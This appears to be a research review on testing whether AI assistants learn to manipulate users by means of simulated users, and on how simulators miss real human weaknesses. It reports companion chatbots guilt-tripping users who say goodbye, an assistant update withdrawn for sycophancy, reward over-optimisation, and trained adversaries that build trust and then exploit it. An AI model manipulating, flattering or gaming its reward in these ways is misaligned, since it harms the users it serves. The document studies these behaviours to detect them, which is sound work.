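The protocol below combines tests from separate studies and is not an established procedure. It begins after a search has found strategies that move the simulated user well above its no-influence baseline. The developer should run the search several times and keep the runners-up, because one very successful strategy can prevent others from appearing in the results.

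1. **Group the strategies.** Sort the conversations by how the assistant gets its result, such as by repetition or false scarcity, and pick a few examples from each group. A thousand conversations may contain only three tricks. If the same odd trick wins every time, it may be an artifact, although a powerful real tactic would also win every time.
2. **Replace the wording.** Try a paraphrase, then nonsense of equal length. If the paraphrase doesn't work, the effect depends on the exact words and is probably an artifact, though a good slogan can also depend on its exact words. If the nonsense works, the simulated user is not responding to the meaning.
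3. **Swap the simulator.** Use one built on another company's model or, better still, one of a different kind. If the effect disappears, it was probably peculiar to the first simulator, but the second may lack a weakness that people have. If the effect remains, it may be genuine or the simulators may share an error.
4. **Remove the persona.** Keep the task but delete the description of the person. If nothing changes, the response comes from the underlying language model and not from the kind of person it was playing. If the effect disappears, check whether the description wrote the weakness into the simulated user.
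5. **Ask people about the simulated reply.** Show them the conversation up to that point, mix in real replies, and ask how many people out of 100 would answer that way. A low number suggests an artifact, while a high one means only that the reply is believable.
6. **Run a small, harmless check on people.** Use the tactic on consenting adults in a choice that costs them nothing, such as which of two free mugs to take. Compare them with a group that has the same conversation without the tactic, and explain the test afterwards. A clear effect is evidence of a genuine susceptibility.

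The hypothetical online shop shows why one test is not enough. Suppose its simulated customer buys after hearing any short phrase three times. The no-influence baseline is 10% throughout.

| Version of the test | Repeated phrase | "Only two left" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 30% |
| Paraphrase | 88% | 29% |
| Nonsense of equal length | 86% | 10% |
| Another simulator | 10% | 24% |
| No persona | 90% | 22% |

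The repeated phrase still works when paraphrased, which on its own would suggest that customers respond to its meaning, but the nonsense version and the second simulator show that the effect is an artifact. The false claim about stock still works in every test where a real human weakness should, so it is worth testing on people.

The nonsense test works like a placebo test. As *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) explains, a real effect should not appear where it logically can't. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) applied a placebo test to language models that judged cases using written explanations. The models were right 47.9% of the time with real explanations, 45.8% with placebo ones and 45.0% with none. None of these differences was significant, so there is no sign that the content of the explanations helped the models.

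In the third step, the developer should compare the size of the effect as well as the ranking of the strategies. When Liu and colleagues replaced their simulated user with a general instruction-following language model, the ranking of 12 companions barely changed, but every companion's score rose by about half a point. Agreement between simulators is also weaker evidence if they have similar origins, as the persuasion study with three simulated targets showed.

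Deleting the persona in the fourth step may lead the model to play a different kind of person. The developer can check for this with the test for user drift that Lin and colleagues propose.

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) provides a partial precedent for the fifth step, although its simulator represents a system of rules rather than a person. Eight annotators checked how the simulator had interpreted 64 strategies, with two annotators per strategy. The simulator had recorded specific actions for 46 of the strategies, and both annotators found its interpretation reasonable for 34 of those 46. The researchers also asked the language model which of two plans the simulator would score higher, and the model could not reliably tell. They take this as evidence that the strategies were not simply artifacts, but the evidence is fairly weak because training can reinforce a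 trick that a model can't identify when asked.

A small trial on people can rule out only large effects. If the repeated phrase raised choices from 10% to 90%, a trial with ten people in each group would very probably detect it. The developer would need about 200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 20%.

### Simulated shoppers and a bad assistant

A simulated user can also fail by not reacting when a person would. Searching for the strongest reactions won't reveal this, so researchers have changed the assistant's behaviour and checked whether simulated users change theirs.

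*ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, collected 4,146 shopping conversations with 897 paid participants. The system randomly sent about 80% of the tasks to a helpful assistant and the rest to a deliberately bad one, which misread keywords, dwelt on irrelevant details and searched the catalogue poorly. After each task, participants went back through the conversation and rated how they had felt at every turn. They reported more frustration and less satisfaction with the bad assistant.

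The researchers then gave two simulators access only to conversations with the good assistant. One was fine-tuned on them, and the other looked up three similar real conversations before each reply. When talking to the bad assistant, both showed more frustration, asked for clarification more often and accepted fewer recommendations, much as real shoppers did. A role-playing simulator without this data mostly stayed polite and patient, according to Meshi and Goldman's (2026) summary for Google, also titled *ConvApparel*.

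A separate test checked whether the conversations sounded human. A trained classifier gave the simulated conversations an average probability of 0.004 of being human, no matter how the simulator was built. Much of the difference was in word choice, since a simple program that used only single words and word pairs was right 92% of the time. The fine-tuned simulator was therefore easy to recognise as a machine, even though it reacted fairly realistically.

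Meshi and colleagues tested only one kind of bad assistant, though, and it was unhelpful rather than manipulative. A simulated shopper that gets annoyed by irrelevant trivia may still give in to flattery far more easily than a person would. The study also used a language-model judge to measure the simulators' frustration, and that judge tends to exaggerate differences between assistants.

### Replaying what a user objected to

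*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) presents a test that needs only recordings. It uses 89 real sessions in which people worked with AI coding agents and objected to something an agent did, such as saving a change too early. A language model extracted from each recording what the user wanted, what would satisfy them and what had prompted each request. The simulated user acts on this information, so it complains about an early save, for example, only if the new agent also saves too early.

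The researchers replayed each session with two agents. They told one to repeat the actions that the real user had objected to and the other to avoid them. A realistic simulated user should be easier for the second agent to satisfy. They scored each replay as

score = share of goals met × (real user's messages + 1) / (simulated user's messages + 1)

where both counts leave out the opening request. An agent that meets 80% of the goals scores 1.6 if the simulated user sends three messages where the real user sent seven.

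With the *SWE-WhatIf* simulator, the agent that avoided the unwanted actions won 66.3% of comparisons, counting a tie as half a win. With three other kinds of simulator, it won between 50.6% and 55.6%, not significantly more than the 50% expected by chance.

One of the three simulators worked from a script of the real user's later messages. When the researchers compared its replies with the real user's at the same points in the recordings, it scored 51.3 out of 100, almost as high as *SWE-WhatIf* at 53.2. But in 96.1% of its replays with new agents, it at some point simply accepted what the agent had done or told it to continue. Comparing a simulator with recorded replies can miss this excessive agreeableness, which appears only when the agent does something new.

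Kim and colleagues had no replies from real users to the new agents, so they could check only whether the difference between the two agents went in the right direction. In about half of its replays, their own simulator also asked for extra work that the real user had never requested.

### Real weaknesses that a stress test can miss

Raters can reject a weakness as implausible even when people really have it. Participants in the vision experiments reported what they saw themselves, but someone rating a simulated reply has to predict how another person would respond, which people seem to find hard. Meshi and colleagues asked outside raters to judge shoppers' satisfaction from the conversations, and the ratings had a rank correlation of only about 0.16 with the shoppers' own reports, where 1 is perfect agreement. A language-model judge did about equally badly, yet its ratings matched the outside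 raters' much more closely (0.58). Agreement among raters is therefore poor evidence that they are right about the user.

Some real human weaknesses also sound implausible. For example, few people would expect that images altered to fool a computer can sway human choices too. A strategy that fails only the plausibility rating should still go on to the human check if the developer can run one safely.

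Ratings of ordinary conversations are even less useful for finding artifacts. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) chose its simulated user by having five internal experts rate the realism of six models in ten scenarios. This is a sensible way to reject an obviously unnatural simulator, but the rated conversations did not include a policy searching for the simulator's weaknesses.

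Developers can also search for simulated user behaviour that makes an agent fail. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) does this while requiring the simulated user to keep the same goal, provide the necessary information and behave plausibly. Withholding information until a certain point in the conversation was a common way to cause failures. Human annotators largely supported the automated checks of whether the behaviour was valid. The method makes simulated users more demanding, but it doesn't make them vulnerable in the ways that people are.

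A stress test can't detect vulnerabilities that the user model omits. The shop's late-night pressure, for example, would never make the list of strategies to check. A simulated customer that never responds to anything would therefore pass. Liu and colleagues ran into a version of this problem with one of their measures, which counts how often a simulated user reveals deep vulnerabilities to an upsetting companion. Used alone, it would give the best score to a simulated user that never reveals anything to anyone.

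## Human vulnerabilities that simulators leave out

Researchers must compare a simulated user with people to find the human vulnerabilities it lacks. They can give both the same tasks, or study how people respond to chatbots that behave like the ones they use every day.

### The same tasks for simulated and real customers

In two studies from 2026, researchers used people in place of the simulated customer in τ-bench, a widely used set of customer-service tasks. The customer follows written instructions, such as to return an air purifier, and chats with an AI agent that can look up and change orders. The agent succeeds if the shop's records end up exactly right and it has given the customer all the information the task requires.

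In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested one agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, with different language models playing the customer. The agent's success rate on 115 retail tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%, depending on which model played the customer. A developer who tested two equally good agents with different simulators could therefore think one was almost 9 points better.

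The researchers then gave 18 of the tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They picked three tasks for each of the six success rates the agent could have in five attempts with a simulated customer, from 0% to 100%, so its average success rate with simulated customers was 50%. With people in the United States the average was 45.2%, but the gap was much larger at particular levels of difficulty. On tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulated customer, it succeeded in 30.8% of attempts with people. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded in only 39.0%.

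To measure the mismatch, they calculated

calibration error = Σ wᵢ · |hᵢ − sᵢ|

where hᵢ and sᵢ are the success rates with people and with simulated customers at difficulty level i, and wᵢ is the share of human attempts at that level. Because the formula ignores the sign of each gap, overestimates and underestimates can't cancel out. The error for participants in the United States was 15.1 percentage points. Even a perfect simulator would have had some error, because a task can fail five times in a row through bad luck and would then go better with any new group of customers.

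Bad luck in sorting the tasks doesn't explain why the simulated customer matched some groups better than others, since everyone drew from the same 18 tasks. These are the results for participants aged 18 to 34:

| Participants | Calibration error | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |
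| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |

The differences in success between countries were not statistically significant, but the difference between the two American groups was. Across all ages, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English (SAE), with a calibration error of 11.7, and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), with a calibration error of 20.3. The gap remained after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. However, they recruited only White SAE speakers and only Black AAVE speakers, and they cannot fully separate dialect from other differences between the groups. A developer who checked the simulator only against SAE speakers would have found an average success rate of 50.6%, close to the simulated 50%, and might not have checked other groups.

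Conversations with simulated customers also failed for different reasons than conversations with people. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers and 24.5% of those with people. The customer caused most of the failures with people, for instance by misunderstanding something or following only part of the instructions. Simulated customers make these mistakes less often, which matters for manipulation because people are easier to take advantage of when they misunderstand what they are agreeing to.

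Zhou and colleagues used a newer agent, added airline tasks, and had three people attempt each of 165 tasks. They scored simulators from 0 to 100 on how closely they matched people in six respects, including conversational style, reactions to mistakes and ratings of the agent. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best simulator scored 76.0. The agent succeeded with 63.6% of real customers and with up to 77.8% of simulated ones.

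Real customers were much blunter than simulated ones. They used three words or fewer in 29% of their messages, compared with 1% for a GPT-4o customer, and polite words in 15.3%, compared with 49.0%. When the agent made a mistake, some people complained that it was ridiculous, whereas simulated customers often politely suggested trying something else. Simulated customers also rated the agent too generously. When GPT-5.1 rated conversations that people had also rated, it overestimated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale and its overall performance by 18%.

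In both studies, people played customers but had no real order at stake, and neither study tested manipulation. The studies show that simulated customers lack much of the impatience, confusion and variety of real people, but not which of these an assistant could exploit.

### Attempts to make simulated users more human

Simulators can still be useful for ordinary evaluation despite these results. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which people used an assistant for maths tutoring or writing a document. When simulated users received profiles describing a person's background and message style, their ratings of assistants had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with human ratings. That may well be good enough for choosing between tutoring assistants.

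Instructions to behave more realistically can backfire, though. Zhou and colleagues told one simulator to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, and the overall score dropped from 70.9 to 64.6. *RealUserSim* also reports that simulators tend to exaggerate hand-written instructions. To address this, it uses behavioural profiles extracted from more than 14,000 real conversations, which raised the rate at which simulated users matched real ones from 24.2% to 45.3%.

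Another option is to train a model to imitate people. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, giving a small model written criticism as well as scores. The trained model matched or beat the much larger GPT-5.4 on six of ten tests of human-like behaviour. On one of the other four, which tested how well models reproduce students' wrong answers in mathematics, it scored 0.56 against GPT-5.4's 0.57. That test comes closest to measuring how well a model reproduces a human weakness, but none of the ten measures whether a simulated person gives in to pressure when a real one would.

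### Predictions that make people too rational

Some omissions concern how people decide. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) asked language models to predict which of two gambles people had chosen in almost 10,000 problems from an earlier experiment. A simple rational rule is to pick the gamble with the higher expected value, which is the average payoff over many plays. Someone following this rule would choose a 50% chance of $100, which has an expected value of $50, over a certain $40, but many people would take the $40.

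People's choices had a correlation of 0.48 with this rule. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before predicting those choices, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule but only 0.61 with the choices. The result was similar when the researchers told the model to choose as if it were a participant. Models that answered immediately were less rational, but not in the way people are. GPT-4-Turbo's immediate answers, for example, fitted a pattern of sometimes ignoring the probabilities. In one test, GPT-4o's predictions of what monkeys would choose were closer to people's actual choices than its predictions of what people would choose.

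People also assume that others are more rational than they are. In a second task, Liu and colleagues asked models to infer what someone wanted from their choices, and compared the models' answers with people's answers from an earlier study. GPT-4o's inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with people's, because both assumed that the person chose rationally. A simulated user that is too rational may therefore seem natural to a human reviewer, which is another reason not to rely on plausibility ratings.

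Later research is more mixed. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that models trained to reason before answering were consistently more rational than models that weren't, across several model families. Developers who use the newest reasoning models as simulated customers may therefore leave out even more human weaknesses. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested many models on economic and financial decisions. Larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, such as attitudes to risk, but often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs, such as forecasting. A developer therefore can't assume that a simulator with one human bias also has the others.

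Language models have many human-like biases. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) explains them as imitation of the people described in the training text, and suggests that scientific papers about a bias may make models more likely to show it, even though the papers label it as an error. If so, simulators will be better at reproducing weaknesses that people have written about extensively. A weakness that psychologists have not yet described, or that appears only with a new kind of product, will have left fewer examples to imitate.

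Simulators can also leave out how a person's situation changes their biases. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) examined how people's biases change when they have a lot to keep in mind. Most models told to act like a human, with no mention of biases, did not reproduce this change. Describing the biases helped. GPT-4.1 did fairly well without the description and better with it, so not every model has this gap, but the developer of the online shop would be unwise to assume that a simulated customer becomes more impulsive when tired.

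### Consistent raters that hid a problem

The clearest measured case of false reassurance concerns the ratings used to train assistants. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) wanted to replace paid raters with language models that choose the better of two replies. Developers use such choices to train a reward model, a program that predicts which replies people will prefer, and then train the assistant to score well on it. With human raters, this works up to a point. After that, the assistant begins to exploit the reward model's errors, and its score keeps rising while people like its replies less, a problem called over-optimisation.

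The researchers first used GPT-4 with a single set of instructions as the rater. It agreed with human raters about as often as they agreed with one another (65% against 66%), which is excellent by the usual standard. But assistants trained on its choices showed no over-optimisation. A developer relying on it would have reached what Dubois and colleagues call a "false conclusion", that it was safe to optimise for much longer. The simulation also ranked one training method, which generates 1,024 replies and keeps the highest-scoring one, well above reinforcement learning, contrary to the results with people.

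The simulated rater lacked human inconsistency. The researchers measured how often a new verdict differed from the majority of three others on the same replies, and found a rate of 0.35 for people and 0.10 for GPT-4. They then built a pool of 13 simulated raters from different models and instructions, and randomly reversed a quarter of the verdicts. This raised the rate to 0.43, and over-optimisation appeared. Reversing verdicts seemed to be enough on its own to cause this, but the effect was strongest with both changes. The researchers suggest that inconsistent ratings make the reward model less accurate, which leaves the assistant more errors to exploit.

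Training on more realistic, inconsistent simulated raters did not improve the assistant. People preferred the starting assistant's replies to those of a reference model 44% of the time. After reinforcement learning, that rate was 43% with the inconsistent simulated raters, 50% with the single GPT-4 rater, and 55% with human raters. A company would choose the consistent GPT-4 rater to train a good assistant, but it would need the inconsistent pool to find out what could go wrong with human ratings. If the shop trains its assistant on consistent simulated customers and also uses them to check for manipulation, the check may miss dangers that come from human variability.

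This experiment covered only single replies to fairly simple requests, and inconsistency is not in itself a susceptibility to manipulation. But the experiment shows that leaving out one human trait can make optimisation look safe, even when a simulator agrees well with people on average. Dubois and colleagues could identify the missing trait because they had also run the training with human raters.

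### Weeks of conversation

Some weaknesses take time to appear. Most of the training studies simulated conversations of one to about ten exchanges, and the simulated user started each conversation with no history. Real people return to the same chatbot day after day and may become attached to it.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three versions of the chatbot (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, impersonal or free choice). At the end, they measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

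People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier at the end of the trial, socialised less, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, and their daily averages ranged from about one to 28 minutes. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, people who were becoming lonelier may have talked to the chatbot more, or something else, such as losing a job, may have caused both. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one at all made people more or less lonely.

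The assigned conditions give better evidence of cause. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness compared with free choice, but also reduced dependence. However, the researchers adjusted for time spent, which can distort the estimated effects because the conditions themselves changed how much time people spent. On average, people used the engaging voice for 6.2 minutes a day and the text version for 4.4.

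The results therefore don't show that ChatGPT causes loneliness. They show developers of simulated users that people differ greatly in how much they use a chatbot and how attached they are to it, and that a test would need to run for simulated weeks to represent this. The participants may have been less vulnerable than the people who most need protection, since 71.5% had never used a companion chatbot.

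### Saying goodbye to a companion

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, and they earn more when users stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports that users of these apps often say goodbye before leaving, although they could just close the app. In records from three chatbots, between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations contained a farewell. Farewells were more common in longer conversations, and appeared in more than half of some of the longest. A farewell signals that a user is about to leave, and the most engaged users say goodbye most often.

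The researchers next tested six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then said goodbye. In 37% of 1,200 farewells, the companion replied with one of six manipulative tactics. It sometimes tried to make the user feel guilty for leaving so soon or hinted at something interesting the user would miss. The audit doesn't show whether the companies designed these replies or the chatbots learned them in training.

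De Freitas and colleagues tested the tactics in experiments on 3,300 adults in the United States. Manipulative farewells increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Because the researchers controlled which farewell participants received, this is evidence that the farewells caused the increase, although a ratio can be large when people would otherwise have left almost immediately. Participants stayed out of curiosity, or out of anger at the attempt to hold them back, rather than because they were enjoying themselves. The tactics also made them feel more manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app.

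This combination of methods seems a good model for other tests. The simulated user only had to elicit the companion's behaviour, which takes ordinary small talk and a believable goodbye. The researchers didn't use it to estimate the behaviour's effect on people, so it didn't have to react to "Please don't leave" as a person would. A typical simulated user would be a poor guide to that effect. It stops when its task is done or the program ends the conversation, so it has no wish to leave that guilt could overcome.

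### Rewards from real users

An assistant can learn to exploit these weaknesses directly if its reward comes from the people who have them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The episode fits the worry that people reward flattery in the moment and regret its effects later, but it cannot isolate the cause because the company had changed several things at once.

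*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a more direct use of user reactions at Meta, where users of the Meta AI chatbot can mark a message with a "Love" reaction. Researchers trained a reward model to predict these reactions, then used it alongside reward models for helpfulness and safety to train chatbots. They noticed that the model trained on reactions sometimes penalised the chatbot for refusing a request, even when refusing was right, because users seldom give refusals a "Love" reaction. This distortion came from genuine human reactions, so a simulator that matched those reactions more faithfully would reproduce it.

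Only about 0.1% of messages on Meta's platform receive a Love reaction, so a small group of users could have a large influence on the reward. Suppose that 2% of users give a Love reaction to one message in 50, and everyone else to six in 10,000. The overall rate would still be about 0.1%, but the 2% would provide 40% of all reactions. If these users are unusually attached to the chatbot, training will favour whatever appeals to them. A simulation in which every user is equally likely to react would miss this.

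Reports of chatbots reinforcing delusions, and of people letting a chatbot make important decisions for them, raise the same problem of time and selection. They can show that a dangerous pattern exists, but not how common it is or whether the person would have become ill anyway. They are still useful for designing simulated users because they describe people whose beliefs change over many conversations, which a brief chat with an average customer would never represent.

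### How a sample misses a small group

Developers often try to represent variety by giving a simulator many personas. Suppose that 2% of real users have a particular vulnerability, and a developer draws 50 personas at random from a realistic population. Each persona has a 98% chance of not belonging to the group, so the chance of missing the group entirely is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

or 36%. Drawing 149 personas reduces it to just under 5%. Someone still has to notice the one or two unusual conversations among all the others, but the sampling problem is easy to solve because simulated users are cheap.

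A harder problem is that the simulator may not react as a vulnerable person would even when its persona describes one. Let q be the chance that it does. If a share p of the population is vulnerable, the chance that n personas include no vulnerable reaction is

(1 − pq)ⁿ

For p = 2%, this gives:

| Chance that the simulator reproduces the vulnerability (q) | Chance that 50 personas miss it | Personas needed to bring that chance below 5% |
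|---|---|---|
| 100% | 36% | 149 |
| 10% | 90% | 1,497 |
| 0% | 100% | No number is enough |

In the last row, the developer could run a million conversations and find nothing. The large sample would make the margin of error very small, but the result would apply only to people without the vulnerability. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained could find the vulnerable 2% of simulated users because the researchers had made those users reward harmful replies.

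The value of q is hard to estimate for any given vulnerability, but there are reasons to expect it to be low for unusual people. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) summarises earlier research in which language models played average people well but understated how much real opinions differ, giving answers that tended towards the median. Giving a simulated user the persona "lonely widower, aged 71" may change what it talks about without changing how it reacts when the chatbot asks it to stay.

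### Building in a chosen weakness

Supporters of simulation might reply that a developer can write a vulnerability into the simulated user rather than wait for it to appear by chance. Researchers did this in most of the studies that found manipulation in simulation alone. Writing it in raises q for the chosen weakness, and the developer can make half of the simulated users vulnerable instead of 2%, so even a short test will include plenty of them.

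Some evidence suggests that this can work for weaknesses that psychologists have measured. *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics* (2025) gave language models personas based on behavioural traits measured in real individuals, and the models' decisions became more like people's. Describing biases explicitly also helped in the study of people with a lot on their minds. The online shop's developer could give simulated customers a clock, make them more impulsive after midnight, and test whether an assistant learns to wait until then.

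The developer would have to use human data to set how strongly the weakness affects the simulated customer. Otherwise the customer may overreact, as simulators often do when given hand-written instructions, and some simulated people are already easier to persuade than real ones. Without that data, the test can show only that exploiting the weakness is possible.

A more basic limit is that developers can only simulate weaknesses they already know about. De Freitas and colleagues had to examine real conversations and run the apps to learn whether people say goodbye to chatbots and which tactics the apps use when they do. They then designed experiments to measure the effect. A developer who had built a simulated companion user before this research might well have made it lonely, but would probably not have thought to make it put off leaving to hear what the chatbot had to say.

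## Choice tasks where strategies learned on a model were tried on people

Some researchers have fitted a model to records of ordinary human choices, let an optimiser search the model for weaknesses, and tried the resulting strategy on new people. They don't need to know the weaknesses in advance, as they would if they were writing them into a simulated person. They have mostly used very simple tasks, such as clicking on one of two squares, which let them measure the effect on the model and on people in the same units.

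### An adversary trained on recorded choices

*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) applied this approach to three tasks. In the first, a participant chooses 100 times between a square on the left of the screen and one on the right. A smiley face means the choice earned a cent, and a sad face means it earned nothing. Before each choice, a program called the adversary decides whether each square will pay. It tries to get the participant to choose one particular square, the target, as often as possible. It has to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the session, so it can't just pay for the target every time and never for the other.

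The researchers built and tested the adversary in three steps:

1. They took records of 484 people who had done the task without an adversary and fitted a recurrent neural network to them. This kind of network updates an internal state after every choice and reward, so its prediction of the next choice depends on everything that has happened so far.
2. They froze the network and trained the adversary against it by reinforcement learning, giving the adversary a reward whenever the network chose the target.
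3. They recruited 157 new people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. The network now only kept track of each person's choices, and the adversary used the network's internal state to decide where to put the next rewards.

Participants see only the result for the square they choose, and the adversary learned to exploit this. In simulated sessions, it first rewarded choices of the target steadily. Once the simulated participant had settled on the target, the adversary assigned rewards to the other square, where they went unnoticed. The simulated participant also tended to alternate, returning to the target after an unrewarded choice of the other square. The adversary learned to assign a reward to the other square at that point, when it was unlikely to be found.

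### How much of the effect carried over

The network chose the target 76.4% of the time, and the 157 people chose it 70% of the time. With no influence, the expected share is 50%, because the two squares have equal numbers of rewards. The transfer ratio is therefore

(70 − 50) / (76.4 − 50) = 20 / 26.4 ≈ 0.76

About three quarters of the simulated effect carried over to people who had played no part in building the model. This is strong evidence that the adversary had found a real human susceptibility, and that the model only moderately overestimated it.

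Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the people they tested may have differed from the people whose choices they had modelled. The optimizer's curse may also have contributed, since the researchers compared 162 versions of the adversary and kept the one that did best against the network.

They also tried their method on Q-learners, for which they could generate as much data as they liked. A Q-learner is a simple program that estimates the reward from each option and usually chooses the option with the higher estimate. The researchers recorded 1,000 Q-learners doing the task, fitted a network to the records and trained a second adversary against it, again keeping the best of 162 versions. This adversary got the network to choose the target 73.8% of the time and the Q-learners themselves 73.4% of the time, a transfer ratio of 0.98. Choosing the best of many versions therefore reduces transfer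 very little when the model is nearly exact. The larger drop with people suggests either that the model of people was less accurate or that the new participants were different, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

Dezfouli and colleagues used very small networks, with 3 to 10 cells, to limit covariate shift when the adversary led the network away from the recorded sessions. Such networks can represent only fairly simple patterns, which limits how oddly they can behave outside the data. The researchers chose the size by testing predictions on held-back records from ordinary sessions, so only the trial on people tested how well the network worked with an adversary. If a strategy fails that trial, they suggest retraining the model on the new data and repeating the process, which they expect would often work.

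### An adversary trained on the wrong model

Dezfouli and colleagues then swapped the two adversaries. The table gives all the results for the two-square task.

| Adversary trained on | Tested on | Target chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Model of people | Model of people | 76.4% |
| Model of people | 157 people | 70% |
| Model of people | Model of Q-learners | 55.2% |
| Model of Q-learners | Model of Q-learners | 73.8% |
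| Model of Q-learners | Actual Q-learners | 73.4% |
| Model of Q-learners | Model of people | 58.1% |

The last test had no human participants. According to the *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, both swapped tests ran an adversary against a fitted network, so the 58.1% is a prediction about people. It may be too high, since the same model overestimated the effect of the other adversary.

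If the prediction is roughly right, a researcher who used Q-learners as simulated users would overestimate their adversary's effect on people, expecting 23.8 percentage points when it is about 8. They would also conclude that 8 points is the most this kind of training can achieve with people, when an adversary trained on a better model achieved 20.

The adversary trained on Q-learners rewarded choices of the target only occasionally in the first half of the session and never let the simulated participant find a reward on the other square. A few rewards were enough to keep a Q-learner choosing the target 70–80% of the time. The adversary trained on the model of people had to reward the target more often at the start.

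### A reaction test and a game of trust

In the second task, participants press the space bar when they see one shape, such as an orange circle, and do nothing when they see another, such as a blue triangle. Pressing is correct for nine in ten of the 350 shapes. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes, not how many of each kind appeared, and it had no information about how a particular participant was doing.

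The researchers fitted a network to the responses of 770 people who saw the shapes in random order. The adversary trained on this network put more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people were more likely to press by mistake, but still spread them out because people would probably become alert again if many appeared close together. The 139 people who saw the adversary's order made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for people who saw a random order.

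An increase of 2.2 errors is modest, but it is a 23% rise from changing only the order. The researchers excluded anyone who made 32 errors or more, in both training and testing. This removes people who weren't paying attention, but it may also remove those who were most affected.

The third task is a two-player game with ten rounds. In each round, an investor receives 20 units of money and can send some of it to a trustee. The amount sent is tripled, and the trustee decides how much to return. People played the investor, and the adversary played the trustee, which could return 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% each time. Dezfouli and colleagues fitted their model to data from 232 people who had played with a trustee that made random repayments.

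Researchers trained one adversary to play the trustee and earn as much as possible, then tested it on 209 people. It returned a lot in the early rounds, which encouraged people to invest more, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. The researchers had not programmed it to build trust and then exploit it. It earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random.

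The researchers trained another adversary to make the two players' total earnings equal, and tested it on 155 people. If an investor sends 10 of the 20 units, the trustee receives 30 and can return 10, leaving both with 20. But an investor who sends only 4 units keeps 16 and the trustee receives 12, so no repayment can make that round equal. This adversary therefore also began with generous repayments to encourage larger investments, and it produced a smaller gap in earnings than random repayment did. The same method can produce a fair or a selfish strategy, depending on the reward. Both adversaries did slightly worse with people than with the model.

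### The choice engineering competition

The two-square task comes from an academic competition that Dan and Loewenstein (2019) announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*. It was meant to test whether mathematical models are better than psychological intuition at influencing choices. Competitors had the same job as the adversary, under the same limit on rewards. In the static track, they fixed all the reward positions in advance, while in the dynamic track they submitted a program that could respond to each participant's choices.

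Competitors could design their entries by intuition, for example by putting the target's rewards early to make a good first impression. They could also search for the schedule that worked best on a model, since there were about 6 × 10⁴⁶ possible static schedules, too many to try on people.

Dan and Loewenstein illustrated the idea with simulated Q-learners. An intuitive schedule, with the target's rewards first and the other option's last, got them to choose the target 55% of the time. A schedule optimised for Q-learners raised this to 64%, and a dynamic program raised it to 70%. But a static schedule optimised for CATIE (Contingent Average, Trend, Inertia and Exploration), a different model that combines several tendencies in human choice, reached only 53% with Q-learners, less than the intuitive schedule. These percentages are predictions for Q-learners on particular schedules, so we can't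 calculate a transfer ratio by comparing them with the competition's results for people.

The competition tested the entries on 3,521 people. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025) reports that the model-based approach was the most successful. According to Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025), the best schedule was based on CATIE and did significantly better than those based on Q-learning or intuition. CATIE therefore seems to have been a better model of people than Q-learning, although its schedule had worked less well on Q-learners.

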